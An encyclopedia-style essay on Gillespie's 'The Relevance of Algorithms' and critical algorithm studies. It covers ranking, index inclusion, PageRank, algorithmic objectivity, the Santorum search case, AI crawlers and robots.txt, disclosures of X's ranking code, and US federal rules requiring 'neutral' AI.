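# Tarleton Gillespie's "The Relevance of Algorithms" and critical algorithm studies

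## The essay and its central claim

"The Relevance of Algorithms" is an essay by the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie about the computer procedures that select what people see when they search the web, open a social media feed or look at a list of trending topics. It appeared in 2014 in *Media Technologies*, an MIT Press collection that Gillespie edited with Pablo Boczkowski and Kirsten Foot. Gillespie argues that these procedures determine, in practice, which information counts as relevant to public life, and that they rest on assumptions about knowledge that users rarely see. Gillespie calls the essay a "conceptual map", a set of questions for other researchers to ask about particular systems, and it contains no experiments or new data.

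Gillespie was teaching at Cornell University when the essay came out and is now a Senior Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research New England and an affiliated professor at Cornell, according to Microsoft Research's staff profile. The essay came between two better-known works by Gillespie on internet companies: "The Politics of 'Platforms'" (2010), about how those companies describe their role and responsibilities, and the book *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), about how they moderate what users post.

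### How the essay came about

Scholars had been asking political questions about search engines for more than a decade. In *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued that search engines systematically favour some sites over others, partly by design and partly by accident, and doubted that the market would correct this. They wanted public oversight of search engines and disclosure of ranking methods. Granka (2010), a researcher at Stanford and Google, noted in the retrospective *The Politics of Search* that neither had come about ten years later. In 2009 the sociologist David Beer extended these questions beyond search in *Power through the algorithm?*, an article about software that sorts people's online data and shapes their everyday lives, mostly without their noticing.

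The nearest forerunner is Ted Striphas, who took up the phrase "algorithmic culture" from Alexander Galloway. In June 2010, in *How to Have Culture in an Algorithmic Age*, a post on the blog The Late Age of Print, Striphas wrote that Amazon had begun to collect the passages Kindle owners highlighted and publish the most popular ones. A small circle of trusted authorities used to decide what was worth reading and which parts mattered, but now Amazon counted readers' marks and kept its method to itself. In a long reply signed "Tarleton", the commenter, almost certainly Gillespie, mentions an article in progress linking "our contemporary faith in the algorithm" with an older faith in objectivity. The commenter also notes that Amazon's bestseller list excluded "adult" books, however well they sold.

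In the blog post that released the draft, also titled *The Relevance of Algorithms*, Gillespie gave two motives for the essay. One came out of research on how platforms handle what they regard as "bad content". Companies were using algorithms to find and remove sex and violence. They were also using them to steer some users away from questionable material while leaving it in place for others, which troubled Gillespie more. In a 2014 interview with the journalism site Nieman Lab, Gillespie later compared this to a video rental shop that puts its pornography in a back room and makes rules about who goes in. A platform can do the same with far more knowledge of the customer, and the algorithm that delivers what a person searched for can also hold back what the company thinks that person does not want. Moderation of this kind is hard to study apart from search and recommendation.

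Gillespie's other motive was the anthology he was helping to assemble. He wanted to contribute an essay in its spirit, stepping back from the research to name an emerging concern for colleagues in communication, sociology, information science, and science and technology studies (the study of how science and technology take shape within society).

Gillespie posted a draft of the essay in November 2012 on Culture Digitally (2012), a scholarly blog that Gillespie had co-founded, and expected the book containing it to appear in the fall of 2013. On 3 May 2013 Gillespie gave a talk based on the chapter, which Helmond wrote up in *Notes from #MIT8*. Two weeks later Gillespie presented the essay at a conference called "Governing Algorithms". NYU Law reported that Kate Crawford responded there with ten vignettes on whether an algorithm can be "agnostic", and Martha Poon with a discussion of algorithms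 that firms run for profit. By August, *Governance by algorithms*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, had used the essay's six dimensions. The book was published on 24 January 2014, according to Penguin's listing for *Media Technologies* (2014), so the search engines and feeds the essay describes are those of 2012.

### Algorithm, index and signal

Gillespie defines algorithms broadly, as "encoded procedures for transforming input data into a desired output". This would include procedures that aren't software, such as directions for getting across town or the formulas astronomers use to predict a planet's position. On this view, a computer is a machine for storing data and running such procedures on it.

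A definition that wide takes in payroll programs and long division, so most of the work falls to a narrower term. A *public relevance algorithm* is one that selects what is most relevant from data made of people's own activities, preferences and expressions. Long division is out. A search engine that learns from links and clicks is in. (Gillespie went on worrying about the word. In a draft for a volume of digital keywords, Gillespie (2014), in *Algorithm*, cautioned that it carries several meanings, which people easily run together.)

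The *index* is the stored collection of items from which a search engine or feed can choose. A page outside the index cannot appear in the results, however good it is. No index covers everything. Around 1999 the web had some 800 million pages by one estimate, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality* cites a study in which none of the leading search engines had indexed more than a small part of them.

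A *signal* is a measurable feature that a ranking system uses as evidence of relevance. The main kinds in Granka's account of web search are the words on a page, links from other sites, and clicks. A page that mentions Iraq often is probably more useful to someone searching for "Iraq" than a page that mentions it once. Links work roughly like votes, with links from authoritative sites counting for more. If people keep clicking the third result over the two above it, the system may move it up. All of these are features a machine can count, which the system's designers have accepted as stand-ins for relevance itself.

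The other systems Gillespie has in mind have the same parts. A news feed draws on posts by a user's friends and ranks them by signals such as past likes and comments. A recommendation system draws on a shop's catalogue and ranks items by what other customers with similar histories bought. A trends list draws on recent posts and ranks phrases by how suddenly and widely they have spread. In each case, the user sees a short list but not what the system left out.

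### Editors and algorithms

The essay's central argument starts from the fact that nobody can find out everything they need to know for themselves, so most people rely on others to pick out what deserves attention. Gillespie told Nieman Lab that being informed enough to take part in a democracy "has always depended on other people". Those people may be biased, and they work for institutions that have to keep themselves going, whether a newspaper, a television network or a social media company. The audience cannot easily check their work, because that would mean reading all the material an editor rejected, and people rely on editors because they can't do that.

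For much of the twentieth century, the public usually relied on what Gillespie calls the *editorial logic*, in which experts choose what information matters. People trust these experts because they have the right training or because enough readers keep buying the paper. The rival algorithmic logic relies on a procedure that people have designed either to imitate some part of human judgment or to find patterns in the traces that users leave behind. Granka, who also compares search engines with news editors, explains that editors decide case by case, while a search engine applies one set of rules to every query and every page, without its engineers considering whether a particular article deserves its place.

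Gillespie's main point is that newspapers and technology companies both claim to pick out what the public needs to know without human error, bias or manipulation, but both have only human means of doing it. Newspapers answer the charge of bias by pointing to professional norms, which people wrote and people apply. Technology companies point to a procedure, but people chose its signals, set the weights and decided what a good result would look like. If this is right, the comparison is between two human institutions, not between fallible editors and neutral machines, and one can ask of each who makes the choices, under what pressures, and who can object.

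Algorithms may be harder to argue with than the old cultural authorities were, as Striphas thought. Those authorities also made decisions in private, but they argued in public, and outsiders could argue back. In Striphas's view, that is why English classes now teach Toni Morrison as well as Shakespeare. "How do you argue with Google?" Striphas asked in a later post on The Late Age of Print. Clicking "not interested" on a recommendation registers a dislike but gives no reason for it. Granka is less worried, arguing that the general principles of ranking are in the published literature, that full disclosure would mostly help spammers, and that users have a say through their clicks. But users can click only on the results already on the screen, which gives them no way to dispute the rule that put those results there, as Striphas wanted to do.

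### A knowledge logic

Gillespie also makes the stronger claim that public relevance algorithms are "producing and certifying knowledge" and represent a particular *knowledge logic*, meaning a set of assumptions about what knowledge is and how to identify its most relevant parts.

Twitter's trends list illustrates such an assumption. Gillespie told Nieman Lab that Twitter gave more weight to a hashtag used across unconnected groups of users than to one used heavily within a single tightly connected group. This is a reasonable way to find out what is widely talked about, but the opposite rule would also be reasonable, because an intense discussion confined to one community may be exactly what everyone else ought to hear about. The two rules could produce different lists even if both ran without error. Twitter could not choose between them by improving the arithmetic, because the choice depends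 on what the public ought to know. Yet it presents the list to users simply as "trends", as if there were only one thing to measure.

Gillespie calls the turn to algorithms "as momentous" as earlier reliance on credentialed experts, the scientific method, common sense or the word of God. The essay asserts this very large historical claim more than it demonstrates it. The case for studying algorithms does not depend on the claim, and some of Gillespie's own later remarks point the other way. In the interview Gillespie compared algorithms with music reviewers and the pop charts, and wondered whether the huge headlines of the penny newspapers were a way of gaming the algorithm by which newspapers sold. The pop charts had been turning crowd behaviour into rankings for decades, and ranking by links also relies on the judgment of the people who made the links. It seems safer to say that counting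 what people do is an old way of deciding what matters, and that software has extended it to far more of what people need to know, at a speed no chart compiler could match and often with a different result for each user.

### The choices behind the mechanism

The claim that a new logic is taking over public knowledge can easily slide into technological determinism, the view that technologies change society by their own force while people merely adapt. Gillespie warned against putting the technology "in the explanatory driver's seat" and said researchers should look instead for the "warm human and institutional choices that lie behind these cold mechanisms". The anthology had the same purpose. According to the description on Microsoft Research's *Social Media Services* page, its editors wanted to treat media technologies as products of social and political practice rather than as a separate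 force acting on it.

This changes the question a researcher asks. In an earlier essay for the magazine *Limn*, Gillespie had written about activists who suspected Twitter of censorship when #occupywallstreet, the tag of the 2011 protests in New York, failed to trend. A determinist would ask what the trends algorithm did to the protest. Gillespie would have the researcher ask why Twitter wanted such a list, who decided its criteria, and how the protesters came to treat a place on it as worth fighting over. Gillespie complained in the same essay that "we do not have a sufficient vocabulary" for assessing these algorithms.

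Gillespie adds that the algorithm looks solid but is a "fragile accomplishment" that holds together only while many people keep it going. Striphas experienced this firsthand when attackers broke into the Late Age of Print blog and planted links to online pharmacies in its posts. The attackers hid the links from readers but left them readable by search engines, which they hoped would count them as recommendations.

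The warning is in some tension with the rest of the essay. In the opening paragraphs algorithms "manage", "highlight" and "certify", and human discourse is subject to "procedural logics", which sounds as if technology is in control. The two can be reconciled: people choose the procedures, which then limit what other people can do. But it takes some care to keep both points in mind, and a reader who remembers only the phrase "knowledge logic" will forget that people choose the procedures.

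### Six dimensions

Gillespie then divides the subject into six dimensions, each with political consequences. They range from how algorithms produce results to what people do with those results.

1. *Patterns of inclusion*: somebody decides what goes into an index, what stays out, and how to make the data ready for an algorithm.
2. *Cycles of anticipation*: providers try to know and predict their users thoroughly, and the conclusions they draw can matter to those users.
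3. *The evaluation of relevance*: every ranking has criteria, which are hard for users to see and which contain political choices about what counts as legitimate knowledge.
4. *The promise of algorithmic objectivity*: providers offer the technical character of the algorithm as an assurance of impartiality, and have to defend that assurance when controversy comes.
5. *Entanglement with practice*: people change what they do to suit the algorithms they depend on, and sometimes turn them into a place for political contest.
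6. *The production of calculated publics*: algorithms show groups of people a picture of themselves, which can alter a group's sense of what it is and gives an advantage to whoever is best placed to use the picture.

Gillespie considered these the most important lines of inquiry but called the list "provisional, not exhaustive" because the technologies and their uses were changing quickly.

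## How information is collected, matched to users and ranked

An algorithm can rank only the information in its database, so Gillespie begins with how information is collected, put into a form that software can process, and in some cases left out. He compares studying an algorithm without its database to studying the speeches at a protest without noticing that some speakers were turned away at the park gates.

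### Patterns of inclusion

Google collects information by sending out crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. It also scans library books, photographs streets, and logs what people search for and which results they click. Each of these involves deciding what is fair to take. Gillespie notes that people in Germany and India who objected to Google's street photographs were objecting to the company's idea of what counts as public.

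Somebody then has to make the material "algorithm ready". A sales-ranking program cannot judge whether a novel is obscene, so a person or another program has to fill in a field marked "adult" with yes or no. After that, the ranking program applies the label every time, treating borderline cases the same as clear ones.

The essay's best example comes from Amazon. Over the Easter weekend of 2009, thousands of books lost their sales rank, the figure behind Amazon's best-seller lists, and dropped out of the main search. Amazon blamed a "cataloging error" and counted 57,310 affected titles, in categories that included health, reproductive medicine and erotica, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon expands on book glitch*. Gillespie's description of them as more than 57,000 gay-friendly books that Amazon had accidentally categorised as "adult" is therefore a little too narrow.

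Wrongly labeling a book as adult could take it off Amazon's sales lists only because the company already excluded adult books from its sales rank, a policy most customers had no way of seeing. When the author Mark Probst asked why his novel had lost its rank, Amazon replied in an email, reprinted in Kenyon Review's *Amazon* (2009), that it kept "adult" material out of "some searches and best seller lists". Several gay and lesbian authors had already noticed missing ranks in February.

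Amazon's "adult" labels also didn't reliably reflect a book's contents. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon de-ranks so-called adult books, including National Book Award winner* (2009) found that a book could keep its rank in one publisher's edition and lose it in another's. The Kindle edition of *Unfriendly Fire* was number one in its category, while a search for the hardcover turned up nothing.

Companies can also keep an item but make it harder to find. At the time of the essay, YouTube left suggestive videos on the site but kept them off its most-watched lists, and Twitter allowed profanity in tweets but not in its trends. Demotion is harder to notice than removal because anyone who looks for the item will still find it.

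Since 1994, site owners have also been able to exclude themselves with robots.txt, a text file of instructions for bots at the root of a website (Calvano, 2025, *AI Bots and Robots.txt*). They can ask OpenAI's crawler to stay out of the whole site with two lines, "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /". Replacing "GPTBot" with an asterisk extends the request to every bot. The file is only a request and doesn't block crawlers that ignore it.

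When Gillespie was writing, robots.txt mainly concerned search engines, which sent visitors in return to the sites that let them crawl. AI companies now crawl the web for text to train their models on, and often send few visitors back. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7 percent of sites named AI crawlers in a Disallow rule. A further 27.2 percent blocked AI crawlers by blocking all bots. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3 percent of the sites it crawled block CCBot, the crawler of the Common Crawl web archive. The two surveys cover different sites, so the figures don't show a trend.

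TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, found that 15 percent of AI page fetchers in Europe had reached addresses that robots.txt asked them not to visit. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* notes that OpenAI states in its documentation that the rules "may not apply" when ChatGPT opens a page at a user's request, whereas Anthropic says that all its bots obey them. Blocking may also reduce publishers' traffic. The marketing news site PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost roughly 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

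Many website owners never choose whether to let AI companies crawl their sites. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, now blocks AI training crawlers on every new domain unless the owner decides otherwise, according to its *Content Independence Day, one year on*. This default shapes what AI companies can collect, and it is the sort of institutional choice Gillespie wanted researchers to look for.

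### Cycles of anticipation

Search providers have to guess what a person who types "jaguar" wants, and providers of feeds have to guess without a query. Gillespie describes how providers do this by combining what they can detect at that moment, such as location, with what they have stored about the user and what they know about other people who seem similar.

The system represents each user with whatever data it can read. Gillespie uses the communication scholar Ellen Balka's term "shadow bodies" for these representations, which emphasize some aspects of a person and miss others. Suppose someone reads a lot about a disease because their sister has it. The system records the reading but not the reason for it, so it treats the reader as a patient and starts showing them what it shows patients. The reader can click only on what they are shown, and those clicks become evidence for the system's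 next guess, which is why Gillespie describes the process as a *cycle*.

Most criticism of this data collection is about surveillance, or how much companies know. Gillespie adds that it matters just as much how little information they are willing to act on. Hunch, a recommendation site of the time, claimed it could predict a user's preferences with 80 to 85 percent accuracy from five questions. If each question had two possible answers, Hunch would have sorted people into at most 32 types.

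The figure deserves some suspicion because it was a company's boast and means little without a baseline. If 75 percent of people prefer the same option, a site that asks no questions and always guesses that option will be right 75 percent of the time. But Gillespie's point doesn't depend on Hunch having been clever. Hunch thought profiles of this quality were good enough for its business, and a company satisfied with its profiles has little reason to find out where they are wrong.

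Matching errors probably affect some users more than others. People with common combinations of tastes will get good recommendations, while a churchgoing farmer who collects techno records will get ones meant for somebody else. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, but tolerating the same errors does more harm when the system decides which news a person sees. Privacy rules would not necessarily help, since a company with less data may guess more crudely. Users also get better results if they describe themselves in the categories the system offers, which gives them a reason to do so and makes those categories look more accurate than they were.

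### From counting words to counting links

Early search engines ranked pages largely by counting how often the search terms appeared, and anyone could exploit this by typing "cheap flights" five hundred times. PageRank, which Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed at Stanford in the 1990s, counts links instead, and gives more weight to links from pages that themselves have a high score. The definition is circular, so a computer has to work out all the scores together. Rieder, a media scholar, called PageRank a "recursive status index" in the title of a 2012 article. The formula is:

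PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/C(q)

PR(p) is the score of page p, and N is the number of pages. The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and C(q) is the number of links on q, so q's score is split equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. If a surfer follows a random link 85 percent of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page, a page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there.

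Take a web of five pages: X links to H, L links to Q, Q links to H, H links to P, and P links back to H. Every page starts with (1 − 0.85)/5 = 0.03. X and L have no incoming links and stay there. Q gets 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.0555. H and P depend on each other:

H = 0.03 + 0.85 × (0.03 + 0.0555 + P)

P = 0.03 + 0.85 × H

Solving the two equations gives about 0.462 for H and 0.423 for P. The last column of the table shows the values if P dropped its link to H, assuming, as is usual, that a surfer at a dead end jumps to a random page.

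| Page | Incoming links | Score | Score if P drops its link to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | none | 0.030 | 0.089 |
| L | none | 0.030 | 0.089 |
| Q | from L | 0.056 | 0.165 |
| H | from X, Q and P | 0.462 | 0.306 |
| P | from H | 0.423 | 0.350 |

P and Q have one incoming link each, so a simple count would rank them equally. PageRank gives P more than seven times Q's score because P's link comes from the popular page H, while Q's comes from L, which has no incoming links. H's link adds about 0.393 to P's score, and L's adds about 0.026 to Q's. Gillespie quotes the programmer Seth Finkelstein, who called this a "shareholder democracy". Each link is a vote, but popular pages have more voting power, as people who own more shares do in a company.

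The link from P back to H also inflates both scores, since each page passes part of its score to the other and gets some of it back. Without that link, P's lead over Q shrinks from more than seven times to about two. Nothing on any page has changed except one link. A circle of established institutions that cite one another would enjoy the same advantage, as would a spammer with two websites. (Google combines PageRank with many other signals, more than 200 by the company's own count when the essay came out, so the example shows how one of them behaves and not how Google ranks.)

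### Can a ranking be biased?

Gillespie argues that there is no independent way to measure how relevant a search result is, and so no independent way to tell whether it deserves a low score. Engineers judge whether the results seem right, or they treat a quick click with no further search as a sign that the user was satisfied, although satisfaction is not quite the same as relevance. Calling a ranking biased implies that an unbiased one exists for comparison. On Gillespie's argument none does, so disputes over rankings can't be settled by comparing them with an unbiased one.

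The premise is hard to disagree with. But the conclusion is too strong, because an auditor can compare a ranking with something other than true relevance.

One option is to judge a ranking by the provider's own description of it. If Amazon's best-seller list omits best-selling books, it fails by that standard, and an auditor can say so without deciding what customers ought to read. This works only if the company has promised something definite. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, head of product at X (formerly Twitter), wants a system that people like, trust and feel is fair. An auditor would struggle to show that X had met or missed that target.

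Auditors can also compare an algorithmic feed with a baseline. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment that used 1,120 synthetic accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election to compare the algorithmic "For You" feed with the chronological "Following" feed. "For You" contained significantly more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning content. The algorithm amplified toxic content by 80.3 percent for left-leaning accounts but had no significant effect on it for right-leaning accounts.

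The Following feed isn't neutral either, since it favours whoever posts most often. The experiment therefore measures what X's ranking adds to a chronological feed, and calling that addition bad requires a separate argument. But the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts is a difference in how the same system treats two groups, and the lack of a perfect measure of relevance doesn't explain it.

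Finally, researchers can ask users directly what they care about and use the answers to measure errors in the "shadow body", the system's picture of each user. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on a standard scale of 19 values, then scored the posts in both of their feeds against the answers. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts clashing with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into "For You". People often reply to things that make them angry, and the system counts the reply as interest.

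Researchers have also tried ranking by such judgments directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ordered people's feeds by a chosen value, and participants could tell the result from their ordinary feed more often than chance. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, ranking by stated preferences looked promising as a complement to ranking by engagement. Participants' comments suggested that platforms keep ranking by engagement because it suits their business, not because it captures what users value.

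Neither stated values nor clicks settle what is relevant. People may overstate how civic-minded they are, and Bernstein warns against feeds that give users only what they agree with. Gillespie could fairly reply that choosing any standard is already a political choice. But an auditor who names the standard makes that choice public, so other people can dispute it, which gives the audit a firmer basis than Gillespie's essay allows.

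### Hidden criteria and what has come out

Outsiders have to run experiments like these because companies seldom publish their criteria in full. Gillespie explains that a competitor could copy a published method, and anyone who wanted attention could tailor their pages to it. There may also be no single method to publish, since Google tests different versions of its ranking on different users at the same time. Since 2014, a European law, an American lawsuit and a decision by X have each made some of the criteria public.

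Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms have to say which criteria matter most and why, and describe any options users have for changing the parameters. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which users can compare with the personalised version. Neither article requires a company to publish its code or numerical weights, and a publisher whose traffic has halved will not be able to learn why from a description of the main parameters.

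At the 2023 trial in the US government's antitrust case over Google search, a Google executive described Navboost, a component that draws on 13 months of records of which results people clicked. The evidence also covered the "information satisfaction" scores that Google's human raters give to results. This fits Gillespie's account of engineers who use satisfaction as a substitute for relevance. The judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and in 2025 ordered it to share some of its index and user data with qualified competitors.

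Google has asked the appeals court to throw out the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026), while the enforcers want it upheld and the remedies toughened (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They also disagree about how to carry out the existing order, and Google says the enforcers' demands go beyond it (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Even if Google loses on every point, the data will go to competitors, not to the public.

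X has published the most about how it ranks posts. Its first release of ranking code, in March 2023, showed how it calculated a post's score. The system estimated how likely a user was to like, repost or reply, multiplied each probability by a weight, and summed the results. A like had half the weight of a repost, and a reply that the author then answered had 75 times the weight of a repost. But NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found that key parameters, model weights and the data were missing, so outsiders couldn't "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown", as X's owner Elon Musk had promised in a post that *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reproduces.

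Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that this did not mean the posts reached two to four times as many people. Reach depends on how users respond and how the system reacts to those responses, and only Twitter could measure that.

In January 2026 X published a new system built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. According to PPC Land, X wrote in the documentation that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considered the Grok-based code less transparent than it looks. Earlier versions had openly shown a preference for posts by Elon Musk, X's owner. A model can still learn such a preference from data, but it would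 be spread across the model's parameters and could not be found in a line of code.

A much larger release followed on 13 August 2026. It included the filters, the working weights and parts of the system that outsiders can run themselves, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Regular posters can also download a file of any labels X has put on their account or posts. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the weight of a reply has fallen from 13.5 to 5.0. A post with a 2 percent chance of getting a reply from a user now earns 0.10 points for that chance, down from 0.27. The effect on the post's position depends on all the other weights.

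This goes well beyond what Gillespie could have examined in 2012, and it weakens the claim that companies must keep their criteria secret. Outsiders still lack the user data that the code runs on, so they cannot reconstruct what millions of people saw. They also cannot tell from the code alone whether X runs the same version on its servers. In July Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check this, as reported in TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Anyone can now look up the weights, such as how much a copied link counts, but not who at X chose them or what they hoped the weights would do.

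## How rankings gain authority and shape publics

Few people will ever look up the weights behind a ranking, even when a company publishes them. They use the results anyway because they believe the results are fair. Gillespie's fourth dimension covers how providers persuade them of this. The last two cover the effects of relying on a ranking. People who want attention change what they do to get it, and groups begin to see themselves in the results.

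### Algorithmic objectivity

*Algorithmic objectivity* is the claim that a result is impartial because a technical procedure produced it. Gillespie considers it a fiction that providers work hard to maintain, since they all intervene when they think they have to. His later article *Algorithmically recognizable* (2017) lists examples from Google. In 2004 the company refused to alter its results when the antisemitic site JewWatch ranked first in searches for "Jew". But it removes spam and pages that infringe copyright, and it temporarily demoted the retailers J.C. Penney and Overstock for optimising their sites in ways it disapproved of. In 2009 it refused to remove a racist picture of Michelle Obama from its image search, then did so when the criticism continued.

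A search engine that made no exceptions would be nearly unusable. The problem is that Google sets the rules for its exceptions while describing its results as something it does not interfere with.

In 1972 the sociologist Gaye Tuchman called objectivity in journalism a "strategic ritual". Reporters quote both sides and put contentious claims in quotation marks so that they can point to the procedure they followed if someone threatens to sue or an editor complains. Following the procedure doesn't make the story true, since both sides may be wrong. Gillespie compares this ritual with technology companies' appeals to their algorithms. One difference is that readers can see the quotation marks in a news story but almost nothing of the procedure behind a page of search results.

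### The Santorum case

In 2003 Rick Santorum, then a US senator, likened homosexuality to adultery, polygamy, incest and bestiality in an interview with the Associated Press. The sex columnist Dan Savage invited readers to turn Santorum's surname into a sexual term, received more than 3,000 suggestions and held a vote. The winning entry defined the word as a by-product of anal sex, and Savage posted it on a site called Spreading Santorum. Readers, bloggers and reporters linked to the site, and the links soon made it Google's top result for "Santorum". It stayed there for most of a decade, above the senator's official site and Wikipedia.

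Savage's page was harder to ignore than earlier pranks because anyone who looked up Santorum would find it. Around the same time, people had linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography, but only someone who typed that phrase would see the joke.

When Santorum ran for the Republican presidential nomination in 2011, he at first said he wouldn't ask Google to remove the site, then attacked Google in a fundraising letter, and in September asked for the removal. Google refused, replying that its results were "a reflection of the content and information that is available on the Web" and that anyone who wanted a page removed should contact its owner. Google's head of global communications added that some people clearly found the page the best answer, because they clicked on it or linked to it.

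The two defences, that Google's technology neutrally reflects what is there and that the public chose this page, are hard to reconcile. If the public's choice justifies the ranking, then it matters how that choice came about, and here a columnist with a large and loyal readership had organised it. Many later clicks came from people who had heard about the top result and wanted to see it, so the ranking was generating some of its own endorsement. Google could answer that it counts everyone's votes by the same neutral rule, but it also discards votes every day by classing links as spam, and it cannot decide what counts as spam by a neutral procedure.

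In late February 2012 Savage's main page fell off Google's first page of results. It was a strange sort of victory for Santorum, because the new top result was an Urban Dictionary entry that repeated Savage's definition word for word, and Savage's blog came fourth. Google had just announced 40 changes to its search system. Commentators put forward three explanations, none of which fits all the facts:

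- Google had improved SafeSearch, its filter for adult material. A Google representative confirmed this privately to Danny Sullivan, a journalist who covers search. But the Urban Dictionary entry had the same words and didn't drop until later.
- Google had become better at recognising official pages, and stopped mistaking Savage's for one. But the page had ranked first before official status counted for anything.
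- Google's spam filter had caught it. But the page only fell, and did not disappear.

Gillespie, who joined Google's competitor Microsoft after doing the research, thinks it unlikely that Google singled the page out, and argues that the case matters more if it didn't. Each of the suspected changes has a sensible purpose, but each also includes a view about public debate. A rule that keeps adult material out of ordinary searches protects a child who types "barbie doll", but it also removes obscene political satire. A rule that favours official pages helps people find a senator's office, but it gives more attention to people who already have plenty. Google could instead have boosted unofficial voices because they have fewer other ways to be heard. Nobody outside Google can establish which explanation is correct, but this part of the argument holds either way.

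### Neutrality as a condition of sale

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows US agencies to buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only if they are truthful on factual questions and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

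The order also gives reasons for this. Americans of all ages will learn from AI, it says, and a model that puts a social agenda ahead of accuracy will mislead them. It cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures, and another that would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other groups. According to the order, the government should hesitate to regulate what companies sell to the public, but it has a duty not to buy such products itself.

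The order was still in force in October 2026, although agencies were applying it differently. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies to put both principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. This guidance lapses after two years unless the office extends it. It repeats the order's wording on neutrality but leaves out "such as DEI". Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language and reminded them that compliance is mandatory.

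The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, has softened the wording of its AI contract clause. Technology companies had objected to the "unbiased AI principles" in the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October. It drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses, and may suspend the model's use at any time. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that formal rulemaking has yet to follow.

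Neither the order nor the guidance mentions Gillespie, and the connection with algorithmic objectivity is an inference. The order and the essay agree that developers build judgments into their systems, so a technical procedure does not guarantee impartiality. They differ on what would remain if those judgments were removed. The order assumes that a neutral answer would. That is reasonable for a portrait of a pope, which anyone can check against the historical record, but much less clearly so for a question about systemic racism, a concept the order lists under DEI. Any answer to such a question will strike somebody as taking sides, and the government, as the customer, decides whether the answer is acceptable.

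The paperwork also looks much like Tuchman's ritual. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers, which may be just a general inbox. They can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. An agency that has collected all this can show that it followed the procedure, whatever answers the model later produces. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

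### Entanglement with practice

Savage's readers made the site *algorithmically recognizable*, Gillespie's term for something its maker has shaped so that an algorithm will detect and distribute it. Most people who publish online do this in some form. Someone who adds a hashtag to a post is writing partly for the software that groups posts. Companies that practise search engine optimisation rewrite their pages around the words they expect customers to type. People also adapt to hide from software. Users of the file-sharing service Napster misspelled singers' names, as in "Britny Speers", so that other fans could still find the songs but the record industry's software could not.

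Gillespie describes a loop between an algorithm's calculations and those of the people it ranks. A provider picks a signal, such as links, because it seems to show what people value. People learn that links count and try to get more of them. The signal now partly measures how much somebody wants attention, so the provider changes the formula, and people work out the new one. Meanwhile, the system still treats their adapted behaviour as evidence of what they like.

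In the Santorum article, Gillespie goes further and calls the distinction between gaming a search engine and linking sincerely "a false one". Activists ask supporters for links, companies ask customers for reviews, and writers send their articles to friends. They all want people to see their work, and they all coordinate to some extent. The distinction does fail in these middle cases, but it is clear at the extremes. For example, the pharmacy links that attackers hid in the Late Age of Print blog were spam by any definition.

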